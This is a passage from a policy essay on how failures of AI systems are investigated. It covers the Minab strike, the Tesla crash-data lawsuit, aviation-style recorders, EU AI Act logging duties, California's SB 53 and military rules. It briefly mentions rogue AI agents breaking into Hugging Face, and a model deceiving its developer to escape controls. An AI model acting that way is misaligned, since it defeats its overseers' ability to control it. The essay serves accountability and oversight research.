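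Soldiers may still need a simple explanation of where the evidence came from and how old it is. If the recommendation to strike the school site in Minab rested on a single old database entry, a line giving the entry's source and date would have taken seconds to read. A reviewer would then have known what to check without needing an explanation of how Maven worked. That might not have been enough, since officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence, but the line would still have been of some use under combat pressure.

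Wood's argument assumes that armies act in good faith and set their software to avoid mistakenly marking civilians as targets, even if that means missing real ones. If commanders choose a threshold that allows many such mistakes, engineers who examine the software after a wrongful strike may find that it worked exactly as configured.

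## Who must keep the records and who may investigate

Engineers can examine a failed system only if someone has kept its records and will hand them over. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the police had the car's computer for about five years. It held the data that the victims' lawyers wanted but could not access.

### The missing crash data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed itself, so it is not a decision-support system, but the driver has to be ready to take over. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They were standing by his parked truck.

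The lawyers wanted the "collision snapshot", which showed what the car's cameras had detected just before the crash. Tesla told them it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's screen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could from the screen unit and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the victims said that switching the computer on could start a software update and put the snapshot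 at risk.

In 2024 the lawyers got the computer from the police. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. A hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart objected and worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data and proof that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with its Autopilot team's testimony that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy.

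The snapshot showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but still planned a path through the truck. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both may be right, since an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, but 1.3 seconds is very little time for someone who looks up only when the car sounds an alarm.

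In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the cost of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy". An investigator who relied on Tesla for the data would have lacked it whether the company withheld it deliberately or mishandled it.

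Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting the company. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be roughly $130 million. The appeal was still pending in August.

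The evidence came out in court only because the family and Angulo could keep litigating for years and turned down a confidential settlement. Tesla has settled at least four other cases before trial. The hacker also told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

### How aviation does it

After an airliner crashes, investigators don't have to rely on a hacker or the manufacturer's goodwill to get records. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the NTSB investigates these crashes, and it also investigated Uber's crash in Tempe.

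| Part of the model | American aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recorders | Airliners must carry crash-proof recorders of flight data and cockpit sound | Logging is cheap, but there is no agreed list of what to log |
| Separate investigator | The NTSB can demand evidence, while a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes and enforces the rules | The developer or the army usually investigates itself |
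| Published findings | The NTSB publishes its report and much of the evidence | The developer or the army usually decides what to release |
| Protected reporting | Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names | A few laws protect some employees |

Of aviation's investigation practices, the use of flight recorders is the easiest to apply to decision-support systems. The log would need to hold the recommendation, the model version and database entries that produced it, and what the user opened and for how long. To let investigators rerun the system, the developer would also have to keep the old version in working order, because a language model can change within days, as GPT-4o did. Aircraft investigators can usually find another aircraft of the same type, since designs change slowly and with the regulator's approval.

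The NTSB can read a flight recorder in its own laboratory, but a large private model may run only on its developer's computers. Investigators would then have to work on the company's premises, as METR's did at OpenAI. They would have a legal right to the records, whereas METR's investigators worked under terms that OpenAI had set.

A wrong recommendation can be harder to notice than a plane crash because it may look like a success, so investigators of AI failures would depend more on people reporting their own mistakes. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations that they promptly report to NASA, but this protection excludes crimes and accidents. An intelligence officer who approved a strike in 20 seconds might fear prosecution, and few governments would promise immunity in such a case. A similar reporting system for AI may therefore work better for near misses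 than for the worst failures.

Separating the investigation from the courts puts victims at a disadvantage, because American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though not the flight data itself. A similar rule for cars would have given Angulo and the Benavides family the snapshot early on, but they would still have had to prove Tesla's responsibility themselves.

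### Why owners limit access

Developers have several reasons to keep outsiders away from their models and records. A thief can copy a model that took an enormous investment to build, and competitors can train their own models on its written reasoning. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and an account of how an attack worked may help the next attacker. A frank internal report can also become evidence against the company.

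Armies worry that an investigation could give enemies useful information. If a militant group learned that changing phones often raises a person's Lavender score, its members could stop doing it, which would make the score less accurate. An investigation may also reveal who the informants are or how much detail a satellite can capture.

These are better reasons for limiting publication than for keeping out every investigator. A vetted team can read secret files and publish a shorter report. The US Air Force does something similar after aircraft crashes. One inquiry takes confidential statements for safety purposes, and a separate one produces a public report. The Air Force runs both, so this arrangement solves the problem of secrecy but not of independence. It also fails if the command doesn't release the report, as with the Minab inquiry.

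### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, but most of them do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and medicine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the act lists, such as policing, hiring and border control | 2 December 2027 |
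| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Never |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an old product for years without the new logs.

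The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but for most of them it gives only the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks. For software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. This is close to what an investigator would need after a wrongful strike, but these entries don't show what the database contained that day or what the reviewer looked at.

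Companies that supply these systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for breast screening, because a missed cancer may come to light a year or more later, and it would have been far too short for the lawyers in *Benavides*.

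The European Commission's *Article 14* is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Suppliers must provide their systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of this tendency and override the output. Awareness may help a little, as it did against commission errors in Skitka's flight experiments. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often users accept wrong advice, so complying with it would not show whether the oversight worked. It also puts this duty on the supplier, although the organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

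For remote identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for the police and border guards. The two checks are not independent if both people look at the same two photographs.

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires suppliers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The supplier then investigates its own system. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful because a quick repair can destroy the evidence. But the article doesn't expressly require the supplier to keep the original version once the authorities have been told, so an authority that wanted to rerun it would have to act fast.

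Sources disagree about when this duty begins. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, whereas *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates in the table. The bank's dates are probably right in practice. Although the amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself, it postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, and without that definition there is little to report on.

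The AI Act's reporting duty is also narrower for medical devices. Their makers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because existing device rules cover other harm. If reports under those rules have as little detail as the American ones that Babic and colleagues studied, the AI Act will do little to improve them.

The July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office much stronger powers over some systems, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office has several powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. It can order a company to provide access and explanations, and to keep all the data needed to assess compliance. It can also enter premises, copy records, question staff and bring in independent experts. A company that refuses risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

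However, the AI Office is a regulator that looks for breaches of the act, and a system can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Its powers over these systems do not cover AI in medical devices. The act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered most of OpenAI's agents, which ran on an unreleased model. A voluntary code may fill part of this gap. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release.

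The act's military exemption, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, covers systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The act could apply if a police force used the same software, but an army using it to choose targets would have no duties under the act.

### Incident laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it threatens someone's life (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

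The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and indicates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

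California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake. He had earlier written a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

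A report on the break-in would have given an investigator little information. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not transcripts or a copy of the model. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and lawmakers may receive them with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). A state summary is due from 2027.

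SB 53 is more useful for learning that something has happened. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which is one part of the aviation model, but it does not create an investigator to follow up and demand the logs. It also excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would help little after a mistake like the one in Minab.

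### Armed forces

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, is about weapons. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition, but Maven does not, because it recommends a target and a person approves the strike.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may point out possible targets to an operator. Maven is intelligence and planning software that isn't part of any one weapon, so it falls outside this category too. This distinction is becoming harder to defend, since Maven's users can also order strikes with it. But even if the Pentagon applied the directive to Maven, it would mainly require tests and reviews before use. Investigators of the Minab strike would have learned from these how Maven performed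 in trials, but they wouldn't have learned what the reviewer saw that morning.

Congress has added little that would help them. Its defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers when it waives the directive, but this duty has the same limits as the directive. The act also requires a common approach to assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. This could cover decision-support software, but the assessments would not record individual recommendations.

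The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also agree to make methods, data sources and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel. An army that took this commitment seriously could keep nearly everything an investigator needs. But the declaration isn't binding, sets no minimum period for keeping records, and gives outsiders no right to see them.

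States have been negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate that ran to the treaty's 2026 review conference. Their 2025 draft covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A treaty built on that definition would leave out Lavender, the Gospel and Maven for the same reason the Pentagon's directive does. When a military insists that a person approves every strike, these rules apply less to the software that person relies on.

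### An accident board for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate serious software failures. METR's proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents is narrower, but the investigations could start sooner because they need only the companies' agreement. A company could therefore refuse to be investigated or set the terms.

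A board with legal powers could order a developer to preserve the model and its logs on the day of an incident, before anyone established fault. In *Benavides*, such an order in April 2019 could have secured the snapshot while it was still on Tesla's servers. The board would also need engineers who could run large models, and a rule for choosing cases. The NTSB opens more than a thousand aviation cases a year, but AI systems produce far more errors than that, most of them trivial. The board could investigate every death and a random sample of lesser failures, since investigating only deaths would overlook the kind of near misses that people in aviation learn from.

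Companies would object that a board might leak secrets or slow down repairs. The NTSB has handled manufacturers' confidential data for decades, which is some reassurance, though a file containing a model is much easier to steal than an aircraft design. Delay is a more serious objection if a faulty system is still in use. Saving a copy of the system before repairing it would avoid most of the delay, though it would require extra storage.

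A board with the NTSB's current jurisdiction would still have no authority over Maven, because the NTSB does not normally investigate accidents involving only military aircraft. Congress would have to give the new board access to classified systems, or create a separate government board that did not report to the command under investigation.
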